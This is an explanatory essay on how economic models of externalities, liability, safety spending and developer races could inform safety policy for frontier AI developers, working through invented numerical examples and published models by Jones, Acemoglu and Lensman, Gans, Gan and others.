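# Turning Economists' Knowledge of Incentives into Safety Policy for Frontier AI Developers

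## What economists know about incentives, and what a policy must add

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the scientific evidence on general-purpose AI, products in healthcare, finance, education and other fields now depend on a small number of models, so a fault in one model can affect every product built on it. Each developer decides how long to test a model, which safeguards to build and whether to delay a release. It pays for these precautions itself, but if it spends too little, most of the harm may fall on people who had no say in the decision.

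Economists have studied decisions of this kind for more than a century and can explain with some confidence why a developer will spend less on safety than society would want. It is much less clear that they can tell a legislature which laws to enact.

### Why the developer's costs differ from society's

The basic concept is the externality, a cost or benefit of an activity that falls on people other than those who decide on it. The British economist Arthur Cecil Pigou worked with the idea in the early twentieth century. In the usual example, a factory owner pays for labour and coal but not for the harm that soot does to the neighbours. A commentary in The National, an Emirati newspaper, applies Pigou's idea to frontier AI but notes limits to the comparison. People could see the smoke, trace it to a factory, measure it and eventually put a cost on it. A frontier model's engineers cannot always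 predict what it will do, and responsibility for a harm might lie with the company that built the model, the company that deployed it or the person who used it.

Some of these externalities are already familiar. When someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers the psychological and social harm, and the product's price does not reflect it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses this example, and adds that companies have less reason to invest in prevention when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, says that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone did not prevent them. This is the researchers' judgement,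 not a measurement, but if it is right, ignorance cannot fully explain those incidents.

An externality can also be a benefit. If a developer publishes a better way to train models to refuse dangerous requests, every rival can use it. Such knowledge is a public good, something that benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. Markets supply too little of it because the firm that pays for the research receives only part of the gain.

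*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a milder version of the problem. It covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes. One provider sells access to an AI system to several competing firms, for instance travel agencies that want a chatbot for customers. The provider first chooses how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each agency. Each agency decides whether to add safety training of its own, and finally the agencies compete for customers. The provider's training improves the system for all the agencies, but the provider recovers the cost only through the negotiated fees, so it may invest too little. The agencies generally invest more than would maximise the industry's joint profit, so policymakers should not assume that competition always reduces safety.

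Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. A fully insured driver parks less carefully. Company law deliberately creates some moral hazard through limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion article on the progressive American news site Common Dreams, argues that limited liability makes sense only if insurance, regulation or compensation addresses the harm that firms do to others. The usual tools (liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds) all pay for harm after it happens, which nobody can do for a catastrophe on the largest scale.

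Then there is the principal-agent problem, in which one party acts for another who cannot see what it does. The public relies on developers to test their models honestly and to act on the results. Developers see the tests, while policymakers, on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s account, have limited access to information about how companies test and monitor their systems. (AI researchers often use the same vocabulary for another relationship, with the human operator as principal and the AI system as agent. For most questions of policy the agent is the company.)

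These concepts are worth keeping apart because a remedy for one can leave the others unsolved. The standard remedy for an externality is to charge the firm for the harm it causes, but the charge loses its deterrent effect if the firm could never pay it, and the government cannot calculate it without seeing what the firm does. Public funding for safety research helps supply the missing public good but does nothing about either problem.

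### An example firm

A numerical example makes the gap easier to see. The figures below are all invented to illustrate the reasoning, because nobody knows the true values for any real developer.

Suppose a developer is worth $1 trillion. Each year, its model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. A safety measure that costs $3 billion a year would halve that chance.

The measure reduces the annual chance of a $10 trillion loss from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000, which cuts society's expected loss from $10 billion a year to $5 billion. Society should want the measure, because it gains $5 billion a year from something that costs $3 billion. The owners, however, can lose at most $1 trillion, if their shares become worthless. The same reduction in risk is therefore worth only $0.5 billion a year to them, and they decline to pay $3 billion for it.

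| | Society | The firm's owners |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the catastrophe happens | $10 trillion | $1 trillion |
| Yearly value of halving the chance | $5 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Yearly cost of the measure | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Net yearly result | gain of $2 billion | loss of $2.5 billion |

The owners in this example know the odds, mean no harm, and want their company to survive. Even so, the measure would pay for itself only if they had at least $6 trillion at stake. They would reject any equally effective measure that cost more than $0.5 billion, even though society would be willing to pay up to $5 billion for it.

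*Radical Optionality*, a work on governing AI under deep uncertainty, grants some truth to the view that the market will take care of safety, because frontier developers have strong reasons to avoid catastrophic failures that would damage their reputations and provoke regulation. The example already counts this motive in full, since the owners lose everything they have in the firm. Avoiding that loss is worth $0.5 billion a year to them, and they will buy every equally effective measure that costs less. A good deal of real safety spending may be of this kind. The market argument is stronger for ordinary failures, where customers can leave long before the damage approaches the value of the company, but it does not hold for harms much bigger than the firm.

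A worth of $1 trillion is plausible. Common Dreams' *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Critics Warn of Potential Threat* reported that Anthropic priced its first public share offering to value the company at more than $1.5 trillion. At that value, the owners' gain from the measure rises to $0.75 billion, and they still decline it. A firm that wealthy could also pay the damages in most lawsuits. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), a legal study of frontier AI, finds little evidence that major developers are judgment-proof (unable to pay the damages a court might award) in the traditional sense. The cap on losses matters in the example because the harm is ten times the firm's worth.

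The example leaves out a good deal, including competitors, and assumes that the owners care only about a risk's expected cost. A real developer that spends more on safety may lose ground to its rivals. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, meant this when he referred to a "race to the bottom, spurred by commercial incentives". Senator Elizabeth Warren quoted the phrase back to him in a letter, which Common Dreams covered in *Ahead of Anthropic IPO, Warren Warns*.

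### The case for asking economists

*How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* is a guide on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do the most good with their time and money. It argues that familiar fields of economics already study the links in the chain that leads to disaster. Growth affects inequality, inequality affects how people vote, voters shape the incentives of the politicians who regulate AI, and regulation shapes the race between firms. Someone who understands one of these links may find a place to intervene. The guide also criticizes economists for mostly treating AI as a question about jobs, when political economy, finance and welfare economics are also relevant.

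Siegmann (2023) comes closer to policy in *Economics and AI Risk*, a preliminary research agenda written at MIT. She proposes that economists study how to steer AI development with a mix of subsidies and restrictions, and how to design oversight, competition rules and arrangements for sharing safety information. She draws a comparison with climate policy, where economists estimated the social cost of carbon, the damage from one more tonne of carbon dioxide. She credits such estimates with refining both the debate and the policy, and hopes that forecasts of AI capabilities and risks could do the same. She notes that the comparison is weak in some respects, because AI may develop faster than the climate changes and be harder to quantify and predict, with much more scientific disagreement.

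The best evidence that economists can turn an insight into a working mechanism comes from outside AI. Duflo (2017), in *The Economist as Plumber*, describes how Alvin Roth redesigned the system that assigns new American doctors to hospitals. The existing theory of matching did not allow for married couples who needed jobs in the same town, and once Roth included them, a stable assignment was no longer guaranteed to exist. He and his colleagues tested candidate procedures on a computer, using data from previous years, and found that their algorithm always reached a stable match. Hospitals and doctors then used it, and it worked. However, Roth had the advantages of a single central market to redesign and records of what its participants had wanted in the past, and no such record exists for catastrophes from frontier AI.

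### The case that they offer only a diagnosis

The Forum guide and Siegmann's agenda consist mostly of questions. The guide asks which taxes, liability regimes or insurance requirements could "internalise" the risk of misuse, that is, make those who create the risk bear its cost. It also asks how liability should scale with a model's capability, and it marks several of these questions as AI-generated. Siegmann asks when society should ban certain kinds of AI development, and how to enforce rules on states that do not believe in the danger. These are good questions, and a legislator who read them all would know what to worry about, but would still have no clause to put in a bill.

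Public debate has the same gap, since a call to "align incentives" on its own states a goal but not how to reach it. DT Next's editorial *Product liability* calls AI an industry "in need of incentives to behave responsibly". Hardly anyone would disagree, but those incentives could be a tax, a prize or a prison term. To its credit, the editorial then picks one mechanism, the lawsuit.

Duflo's lecture explains why economists so often stop there. She takes from Abhijit Banerjee the observation that economists like to think in "machine mode", looking for the button that starts the machine so that they don't have to study what goes wrong inside it. For example, a programme in Tangiers offered poor households interest-free loans for a water connection, but fewer than 10% took the loan. Applying meant taking documents to the municipal office. When researchers visited randomly chosen households,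 photocopied the papers and delivered them, take-up rose to 69%. The incentive was sound, but the paperwork kept households from applying, and economists would not have found that obstacle through any model of household borrowing.

Formal results can also rest on assumptions that hold for ordinary business but not for frontier AI. Carroll (2015) showed that when a principal does not know what actions an agent can take, the best contract is linear, paying the agent a fixed share of the result. The Forum guide, following the UK AI Security Institute, notes that the proof assumes no action can severely harm the principal. The institute is considering AI systems as the agents, but the assumption is no more reliable when the agent is a company with a small chance of doing $10 trillion of damage.

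Models of the same industry can have opposite implications for whether a rule helps. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum level of safety raises investment, although a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues, with one provider and one firm, implied that weak regulation could lower safety. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler cost function and to the bargaining and competition they left out. A regulator choosing between a weak standard and no standard needs to know which model is closer to the truth, and she can't learn that from more algebra.

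Duflo's remedy is to introduce the policy, watch it closely and adjust it, with field experiments where possible. One of the trials she describes, on a subsidised rice programme in Indonesia, covered 572 villages. Governments cannot tune a catastrophe policy by trial and error, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and the outcome that matters most is a catastrophe that nobody wants to see even once. They could still experiment on smaller things, such as which reporting form gets companies to disclose incidents promptly.

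The elementary insights are still useful. Duflo quotes Paul Klemperer, who designed real auctions, as saying that good auction design is "mostly good elementary economics" and that most of the elaborate theory matters less. The simple idea has to be right, and then somebody has to work out the details. Economists who write about AI tend to be modest about how much their field can contribute. The Forum guide calls epistemic humility the first virtue of an economist who wants to have an impact, and Wladawsky-Berger (2025) quotes Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal's research agenda as saying that economic models are among the things "struggling to keep pace" with AI.

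### Six questions for anyone drafting a law

To turn the principle that "developers should bear the cost of their risks" into a statute, policymakers must answer at least six questions: who pays, on what measured quantity, at what rate, who observes that quantity, who enforces the rule, and how the firm will adapt. The wording suits a tax best, but the same questions apply to other policies. For a safety standard, the payer is whoever bears the cost of compliance, and the standard's strictness replaces the rate.

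*Who pays* is hard to settle because AI has a supply chain. An early draft of New York's RAISE Act, as LawAI describes it, placed its duties on developers that spend at least $100 million on training. That settles who owes the duties, but not who ultimately bears the cost. In Tsoy's basic model, the downstream firms bear the whole cost of accidents, and he reports that making the provider liable leads to a similar case. One plausible reason is that the two sides negotiate the fee, so a cost imposed on one can be passed to the other.

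The *measured quantity* on which a charge is based can determine whether a policy has any effect. Suppose the government charges the example firm a flat $5 billion a year for being dangerous. The firm pays, but its decision about the safety measure stays the same, since the measure still costs $3 billion and still saves the owners $0.5 billion. To change that decision, the charge has to fall when the firm becomes safer. Nobody can measure safety directly, so lawmakers use a proxy. Some current rules set a threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that developers can now improve a model by using more computation when it runs, which such a threshold does not count.

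The right rate depends on the numbers that are hardest to get. The example firm will adopt the measure if that cuts its bill by more than $2.5 billion a year, a figure that is easy to calculate because the example's odds are invented. If the true yearly chance of catastrophe were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, the measure would be worth only $0.5 billion to society, and requiring it would be wasteful. The break-even point is 6 in 10,000. No one can currently tell those probabilities apart for a real model. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) recommends a liability regime that attaches a distinct price to failure, but concedes that without actuarial data, the kind of loss records that insurers use, underwriters cannot price the extreme risks and the mechanism will not emerge.

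The question of *who observes* the quantity is a practical form of the principal-agent problem. The RAISE draft required "appropriate" safeguards, and someone has to look inside the company to judge whether they are appropriate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that outside assessments of whether developers follow their own safety frameworks remain limited, partly because no standardised external audits exist. If only the developer can measure its risk, any payment that depends on the measurement gives it a reason to report low risk.

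A policy may turn out to have nobody to enforce it. In September 2026 six AI and chip companies signed a voluntary commitment on frontier AI at the White House. An agency can also have power over a developer but not over the conduct that matters for safety. The American securities regulator, for example, can delay a company's share offering, but as an opinion article in Common Dreams notes, it cannot block one on the grounds that the business is dangerous.

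A one-page argument for a policy nearly always omits how the firm will adapt. A developer that faces a threshold on training can shift its spending to the other side of the threshold. It can move to a country with laxer rules, or formally adopt the $3 billion measure but run it with half the staff. It can also publish its model's weights, the numerical values that make the model work. *How Can Economists Have an Impact on the Risks of Transformative AI?* points out that publication ends all ongoing control over what the model does. A charge on models that the developer still operates would therefore reward it for publishing the weights and giving up the control it needs to prevent harm.

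## How much safety is worth paying for

The example firm turned down a measure that was worth its price to society, but that comparison was easy because the example supplied the odds and the damage. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, tries to estimate what share of national income the United States should spend to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. That might happen because someone uses AI to design a virus, or because nobody can control a superintelligent system. Jones admits that the question first struck him as too open-ended for standard economics.

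Jones is on leave from Stanford and works at Anthropic, according to Platypus Economics, a newsletter by a friend of his. He wrote both this paper and an earlier one on growth and extinction before joining Anthropic.

### From the price of a life to a share of GDP

Jones starts from the value of a statistical life, which American agencies put at about $10 million when they judge safety rules. The figure measures what people will pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $10 million to save one life on average. By this standard airbags are a bargain. Platypus Economics estimates that they cost $6 billion a year across the United States and save about 5,000 lives, or $1.2 million per life.

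The value of avoiding a risk of death is the value of a life multiplied by the chance of losing it. For a 1% risk, that is $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The amount can be this large because the payment protects all the years a person has left, perhaps 40. Spread over one or two decades, it comes to roughly 5% to 10% of income a year.

That would be the right amount only if money could remove the whole risk, so Jones adds a term for how well the spending works. His formula is:

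s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

Here s is the share of income that goes to safety, and δ is the chance of catastrophe. The value of a person's remaining life, v, is about 180 years of consumption. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With cautious values of 0.01 for η and 1% for δ, Jones gets safety spending of 1.8% of GDP.

In his full model, η and δ change as spending rises. His baseline is a single 1% risk of extinction that arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, he finds that the country should spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. The answer moves a good deal when he changes one assumption at a time:

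| Change from the baseline | Best spending, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove at most 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts too | 29.5% |

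Jones also ran 10 million simulations with randomly drawn assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in about a third of the runs, because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it, and at least 1% of GDP in 65% of them. When he let the risk go as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%.

However, the baseline result doesn't match its own assumptions, under which the best amount to spend is nothing. Spending a full year's GDP is assumed to remove half of the removable risk, or a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person but costs each of them $85,000. Even the first dollars, which do the most good in the model, return only about 40 cents each. The mismatch seems to come from the units. Jones uses ten years' income to calculate how much risk the spending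 removes, but one year's income to weigh the cost against the value of life, which leaves out about nine-tenths of the cost.

Spending is worthwhile if the risk is higher than the baseline assumes. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. At 5%, the first dollars return about $2 each. The short formula also still supports spending, though less of it. If people have to keep paying for ten years, its answer falls from 1.8% of GDP to about 0.18% a year, or some $56 billion. The formula gives a positive answer while the corrected baseline gives zero because the formula assumes that the first few billion dollars achieve much more, and nobody has measured whether they do.

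### Growth against extinction

The earlier paper, *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023), leaves out safety spending. It examines how long a society should keep using an AI that makes people much richer but might kill them all. Jones supposes that AI raises consumption by 10% a year and carries a 1% chance of extinction each year, and he says he made up the 1% figure.

In this model, society should keep using the AI until the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the risk. With 10% growth and a 1% risk, that threshold is 10. In the United States, a year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption per person is about $40,000, so the value today is roughly 6. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and gain less from extra consumption, so society should use the AI for now and stop when the value reaches 10.

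How long society should run the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists often assume logarithmic utility, under which a 10% rise in consumption adds the same satisfaction for rich and poor people. On that assumption, the value of life rises slowly, and society should run the AI for 40 years. Survivors would be 55 times richer, but the chance of extinction would be one in three. Another common assumption is that satisfaction approaches a ceiling as consumption grows. In Jones's main example of this kind, society stops after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57% and a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, society should not start at all, even with logarithmic utility.

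If there is a ceiling on how much satisfaction people can get from consumption, even infinite wealth justifies only a limited risk. In a second version of the model, with a one-time risk, people would accept a 4.9% chance of extinction for 10% growth and only 7.1% for infinite consumption. If AI also halved the ordinary death rate, the acceptable risk for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra consumption does.

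Jones says he doesn't intend these numbers to settle whether society should shut AI down. He also finds one implication of logarithmic utility unappealing, that any risk short of certain extinction is worth taking for infinite consumption. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma*, written for effective altruists, adds economic growth that doesn't depend on advanced AI, which weakens the case for accepting high risks. The trouble for a legislator is that a 4% risk and a 33% risk can both be "optimal", depending on how much people are assumed to value additional wealth.

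### When going slower helps

Policymakers may have more control over the pace of AI than over whether it exists. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy with many sectors that can each switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, and some sectors that have switched will be unable to go back. Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster will happen, but each year without one makes it less likely.

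Gradual adoption is best in this model, starting with the sectors where a disaster would do the least harm. In the numerical example, the initial chance of disaster is 20%, and if one is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance has fallen to about 8%. Half of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back, and the damage in each is between one and five times its output. Under these assumptions, full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology raises the growth rate by 0.6 percentage points, and almost 60 years if it raises it by 1.8 points.

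In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. They assume that damage grows with the technology's power, so faster growth also means a bigger disaster. And when most of the benefits lie far in the future, a short delay sacrifices little. Where the damage is smaller than the sector's output, the result reverses, and faster growth justifies faster adoption.

Private firms switch too early because they count only the damage that falls on them. Sectors may also switch in the wrong order. For example, a social media company might profit from AI that spreads disinformation, while the harm falls on democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman show that a separate tax for each sector could correct both problems. A uniform tax can slow adoption but cannot change its order, so they also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until it has a safe record.

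All of this assumes that people learn about the danger simply by waiting. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where people discover harms only by using AI in the real world.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 1 in each of two periods, but there is a 30% chance that it is harmful and also does damage of 4 per period. The expected loss from each period of use is 0.2. But full use in the first period reveals whether AI is harmful, and if society can then stop, it has a 70% chance of gaining 1 in the second period. The expected total over both periods is then a gain of 0.5, so going ahead is worthwhile. If society can't stop, the expected total is a loss of 0.4.

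Gans works out how the chance to learn changes early adoption, compared with a world where nobody learns. An optimist here is someone who expects AI to do more good than harm even without further evidence.

| How harms come to light | If society can undo adoption | If it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Through real-world use | Faster | Slower for optimists; often faster for pessimists |
| Through research, over time | No change | Slower for optimists; no change for pessimists |

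The table supports delay only when adoption is hard to undo, and then mainly for optimists. Gans is considering harms such as lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks, which a government can observe and respond to. His argument for learning by doing does not support risking extinction, since nobody would be left to learn. The case for testing before release is also much stronger when a developer plans to publish a model's weights, because the developer cannot undo publication.

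### What a legislator could do with these results

Even if Congress agreed that the country should spend 1% of GDP on AI safety, it could not work out what the example firm owes. Gilson (2026), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts the total at more than $310 billion a year. Jones's model contains a typical household and no companies, so it can't be used to divide the bill between a careful developer and a careless one. He ends the paper by asking whether to tax GPUs, the chips that train AI models, and spend the revenue on safety research, but he doesn't answer. Acemoglu and Lensman give a formula for a tax, but to use it the government would have to know the social and private damage in every sector. Their tax also applies to firms that adopt AI, whereas frontier developers decide what to train and release. Acemoglu and Lensman concede that there is "a huge amount of uncertainty"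 about the values their results depend on.

A national total also doesn't help anyone choose between projects. Jones treats safety spending as a single sum, with one curve for how it reduces risk. In practice the money might go to testing models for dangerous abilities, guarding their weights against theft or stockpiling vaccines. A vaccine can help against an engineered virus but not against an AI system that has escaped human control, so a government could spend the full $310 billion on the wrong projects without reducing the risk.

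The probability is the most contentious input. Some experts think an AI catastrophe is almost inevitable, while others put the chance far below 1%. In Jones's own version of the model, a risk of 0.1% justifies no spending and a risk of 1% justifies spending 15.8% of GDP. Gans argued in Business & Finance that the exact number matters less than how pessimistic one is. This is nearly true in his model, where the result depends mostly on whether the probability is above or below the ratio of benefit to damage. But if the damage is a thousand times the benefit, that ratio is 1 in 1,000, and experts' estimates fall on both sides of it.

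Disagreement among experts is by itself a weak reason to do nothing. In Jones's model the loss rises in proportion to the probability, so an unsure government should act on its average estimate. If it gives equal weight to an expert who says 0.1% and another who says 10%, it should behave as if the risk were about 5%. High estimates therefore have a large effect on policy unless the government has good grounds to dismiss them. The government still has to judge which experts deserve that weight, and developers' lobbyists are likely to try to influence that judgement.

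Defenders of these calculations can also reply that policymakers don't need an exact figure to see that present spending is too low. Jones told Gilson that the right number is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes in general, even without considering the interests of distant generations.

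This reply is weak on present spending, for which neither Jones's paper nor Gilson's article gives a figure. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims a gap of more than three orders of magnitude, which would put the present total below about $310 million if the target is 1% of American GDP. The post is poor evidence, since it is pseudonymous, was written with AI help, and gives a dollar range that does not match its percentages. Anyone counting would also have to decide whether training a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests is safety research or product development. Still, it would take about a hundred measures as expensive as the example firm's, at $3 billion a year each, to reach $310 billion, and it's hard to believe that developers and governments together spend anywhere near that much.

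The argument for spending more is stronger when it starts from a single project. If each life is valued at $10 million, the lives of some 340 million Americans are worth $3,400 trillion, so a $1 billion project is worth funding if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by 3 in 10 million. Good safety work could plausibly achieve such a small reduction even if the total risk is well under 1%, but someone still has to show that a given project lowers the risk at all.

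## Competition between developers

Suppose the example firm, which has had no rivals until now, competes with similar developers for a prize worth $500 billion, such as a lasting lead in the market. The safety measure slows the firm, lowering its chance of winning by 2 percentage points. This reduces the owners' expected winnings by $10 billion, on top of the $3 billion they would spend on the measure itself. They would now refuse the measure even if the government charged them for all the harm they risk, because it would cut that charge by only $5 billion.

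Society does not lose the $10 billion, because a rival gains whatever chance the firm gives up. If a rule made every rival adopt the measure too, no firm's chance would change and the extra loss would disappear. The table shows the owners' yearly gain or loss from adopting the measure.

| | Rivals do as they like | A rule binds every rival |
|---|---|---|
| Owners lose only what the firm is worth | −$12.5 billion | −$2.5 billion |
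| Owners pay for all the harm | −$8 billion | +$2 billion |

The owners want the measure only when they face both the charge and the rule. The rule alone could still force them to adopt it, but they would have a financial incentive of $2.5 billion a year to lobby against the rule or cheat.

Developers would object somewhat less to the rule if a catastrophe at any one of them would ruin them all, because the rule would then protect each developer from its rivals' mistakes as well as its own. With three identical developers, the rule would be worth about $1.5 billion a year to each firm's owners instead of $0.5 billion, which is still half of what the measure costs.

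*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, presented the first formal model of an AI race, in which teams gain speed by skimping on safety. It used the term "enmity" for how much a team minds losing to a rival compared with a disaster. Later models, such as the one in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), also use the term.

### Speed, safety and the number of firms

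*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Spending on speed improves a firm's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches or exceeds people across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Spending on safety lowers the chance that AGI ends in "doom", but delays its arrival. In the model, when more firms share the same total resources, more of the total goes into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

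When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing even though each would expect to lose by reaching AGI. As an invented example, suppose AGI has an even chance of ending in doom, which is a loss of 150 for every firm no matter who caused it, while safe AGI is worth 100 to the winner. Winning then has an average value of −25, so every firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But a firm that drops out while its rivals continue can expect −75, because it shares in the doom and has no chance of the prize. As Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, firms in this position "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". This could explain why some executives warn about AI and ask for regulation while investing billions in development.

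The critical number of firms also matters for any limit on resources, such as computing power. In this model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI forward. It also makes AGI safer if there are fewer firms than the critical number, but more dangerous if there are more. One plausible reason is that firms that expect to gain from AGI will use spare resources to make it safer, whereas firms that mainly want to beat each other will use them to go faster. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in an industry with few firms.

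Economists do not agree that more firms mean more danger. Polborn (2025), one of the same three economists, found the opposite a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In that paper's model, players compete through an unsafe activity that threatens everyone if it passes an unknown threshold. The danger comes from having at least two competitors, but adding more makes the players less reckless. Perhaps a player with many rivals has too small a chance of winning the prize to risk much for it.

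Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, puts figures on the race. (Gan is an economist at Texas A&M University, not the Gans of the previous section.) Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to spend on making models more capable. Slower research gives safety knowledge more time to build up, and Gan calculates how much danger an extra month of delay must remove before a lab will accept it. If the labs made a single joint decision, the hurdle would be r, the monthly rate at which they discount future profits. For N labs that race, it is:

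N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

The first term is N times r because each lab counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second term reflects competition for the prize, where κ measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning and π is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. With three labs, r at 0.25%, κ at 7.5% and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3% a month, 33 times the joint hurdle.

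Gan applies this to the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field:

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
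| A common rule for all labs | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| A common rule that adds at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

These figures rest on chosen assumptions and are not forecasts. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that three labs would spend exactly half their computing power on research. The share of the danger attributed to the contest also depends on the order in which Gan makes the changes. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule, but if the labs first start to count all the danger they create, the contest accounts for only 39%. The common rule almost stops research, partly because the calculation leaves out what customers would gain from better models.

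### When two firms rush and when they wait

Developers also compete over when to release a product. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two firms that can each release an AI product now or test it first and release it later. Release reveals whether the product is safe. If it isn't, the firm pays for part of the harm and withdraws the product. A firm that releases a safe product early keeps more than half of the market when its rival follows.

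In their formulas, the outcome depends heavily on the size of that first-mover advantage. Suppose the whole market yields $1 billion of profit per period if the product is safe and costs $1 billion in liability if it is not. The product has a 55% chance of being unsafe, any flaw affects both firms' products, and testing always finds it. If both firms wait, they split the market in the 45% of cases where the product is safe, so each expects $225 million. If both rush, each expects to lose $50 million in the first period but gain $175 million overall. The table shows each firm's expected profit in millions of dollars.

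| Early firm's later market share | Both wait | Both rush | Rush alone | Wait while the rival rushes | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 225 | 175 | 170 | 180 | Both wait |
| 70% | 225 | 175 | 215 | 135 | Both wait or both rush |
| 80% | 225 | 175 | 260 | 90 | Both rush |

At 80%, rushing is the more profitable choice whatever the rival does, yet both firms earn less than if both had waited. At 70%, a firm rushes only if it expects its rival to rush, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by the fear of missing out. Rushing is also more likely when the firms' risks are closely correlated, as they may be if developers all build models using similar methods. If one firm's product is safe, the other's probably is too, so each firm expects to face a competitor later and has more reason to enter the market first.

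When testing is less reliable, the firms may instead wait for each other. Suppose tests catch only 75% of flaws, the chance of a flaw is 60%, and the early firm keeps 60% of the market. Each firm would expect $100 million if both released at once, but $160 million if it let the other go first and reveal any flaw. Both therefore wait, and each expects only $69 million. Although the firms lose, society is better off when both wait if an unsafe product would do enormous damage and the two periods matter about equally.

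Choi and colleagues also derive the level of liability at which a single firm would choose the best time for society:

L = D / (1 + C)

Here L is what the firm pays if its product is unsafe, D is the total harm, and C is what consumers gain for each dollar of the firm's profit. The firm should pay less than the full harm because it receives only part of the benefit, so full liability would make it too cautious. If consumers gain $3 for each dollar of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. For the example firm's $10 trillion catastrophe, that is $2.5 trillion, which is still more than twice what the firm is worth.

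With two firms, this level of liability aligns their joint interest with society's, but each can still gain by moving before the other. A government could try to outweigh this first-mover advantage by increasing liability. In the 80% case, raising it from $1 billion to $1.5 billion makes waiting the better choice for each firm whatever its rival does, provided the firms can pay.

Choi and colleagues would rather weaken the advantage itself, for example through public support for open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. This remedy is hard to reconcile with their assumption that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product, because a developer cannot withdraw weights once they are published. Where fear of missing out drives the race, they think direct regulation may be necessary.

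### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma?

People often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. The 80% row above is a prisoner's dilemma, but the 70% row is a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. An agreement to hold back needs penalties in a prisoner's dilemma, while in a stag hunt each side mainly needs to be confident that the other is complying.

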